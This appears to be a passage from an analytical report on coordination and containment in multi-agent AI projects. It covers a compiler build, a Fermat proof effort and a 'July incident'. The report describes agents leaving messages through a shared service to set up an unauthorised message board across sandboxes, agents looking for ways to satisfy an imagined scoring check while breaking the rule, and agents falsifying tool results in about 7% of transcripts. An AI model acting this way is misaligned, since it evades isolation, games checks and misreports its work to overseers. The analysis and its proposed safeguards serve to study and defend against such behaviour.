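| C compiler | Special jobs; claim a task before starting | Git refuses a second claim to a task; automatic tests guard the shared code |
| Fermat proof | Review statements before proving them | The platform accepts only proofs that pass Lean's checks |
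| Fermat rerun | One agent leads and the others help | Separate machines, no internet, a single gateway, checks on commands |
| July incident | Use only the intended method | Separate sandboxes, but a shared service that did not keep its users apart |

Stating a role without enforcing it is often enough when breaking the role would only waste time. If a helper in the Fermat rerun ignored the lead and proved a different lemma, the worst result would be wasted tokens. In the compiler project, Git enforced only part of the lock system, since a thread could still edit the code for a task it had never claimed. That risk was acceptable because the threads were building a compiler inside a container.

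Keeping contexts separate takes more than separate sandboxes. OpenAI had put the agents in different sandboxes, but they all installed software through the same service, which didn't isolate one user's activity from another's. The first agents to notice this could see traces of others working in parallel, and then began leaving messages. Two threads are separate only if nothing one of them does can change what the other reads. The same problem can occur in a smaller team. If the restaurant-bill coder saves its notes in a temporary folder that the reviewer can search, the reviewer may read the coder's arguments even though no handoff contained them.

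The scoring rule is a different case, because the agents thought software enforced it. This belief led them to look for ways to satisfy the imagined check while breaking the rule. A real check might have stopped the flags from counting, but it wouldn't necessarily have stopped the attack, since the agents were already acting as if it existed.

Checks that rely on an agent's own records need protection too. Agents had falsified some tool results in about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to detect. It is safer to keep the record and the check outside the environment the agent can change, as the rerun did with its gateway.

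Better security controls alone will probably not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Developers can also remove some of the motive for such incidents, for instance by screening out impossible tasks or letting an agent report, without penalty, that a task is impossible. The Fermat rerun can't show that its restrictions would have held against the July agents, because its task was possible and its agents had a permitted way to work together.

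### What depended on the shared model

The pile-up on one kernel bug, the overloaded machine and the open channel between sandboxes came from shared code, hardware and services. Using a different model for each agent would not have fixed any of them. The loss of project state in the early Fermat attempts also looks like a problem of scale and tools, because the graph solved it and Anthropic mentions no change of model.

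Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) offers a general explanation for some of these difficulties. Agents work together efficiently when each can treat the others as tools with clear inputs and outputs, and less well when they are long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Locks, exact mathematical statements and a lead agent all move a team towards the tool-like arrangement.

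A shared model may have mattered more in July, when so many agents made the same choice on finding the message board, because agents with the same weights and similar tasks tend to respond alike to the same messages. But GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part, so identical weights were not necessary for this behaviour. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain the behaviour in both models. Nobody has rerun the events with a more varied group.

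Running more agents makes it more likely that at least one will do something rare. Suppose each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting up an unauthorised message board. The chance that at least one of N agents does so is 1 − 0.9999ᴺ, which is 0.16% for 16 agents and 86% for 20,000. If all the agents always acted alike, the chance would stay at 0.01% for any N, but then every agent would do it at once. The July incident resembled both cases. One agent out of tens of thousands started the main board, and once the board was in other agents' contexts, most of them responded in the same way. A trial with a few threads would probably not have shown an agent starting a board, but developers could test how agents respond to one by putting a message from such a board in a single thread's context.
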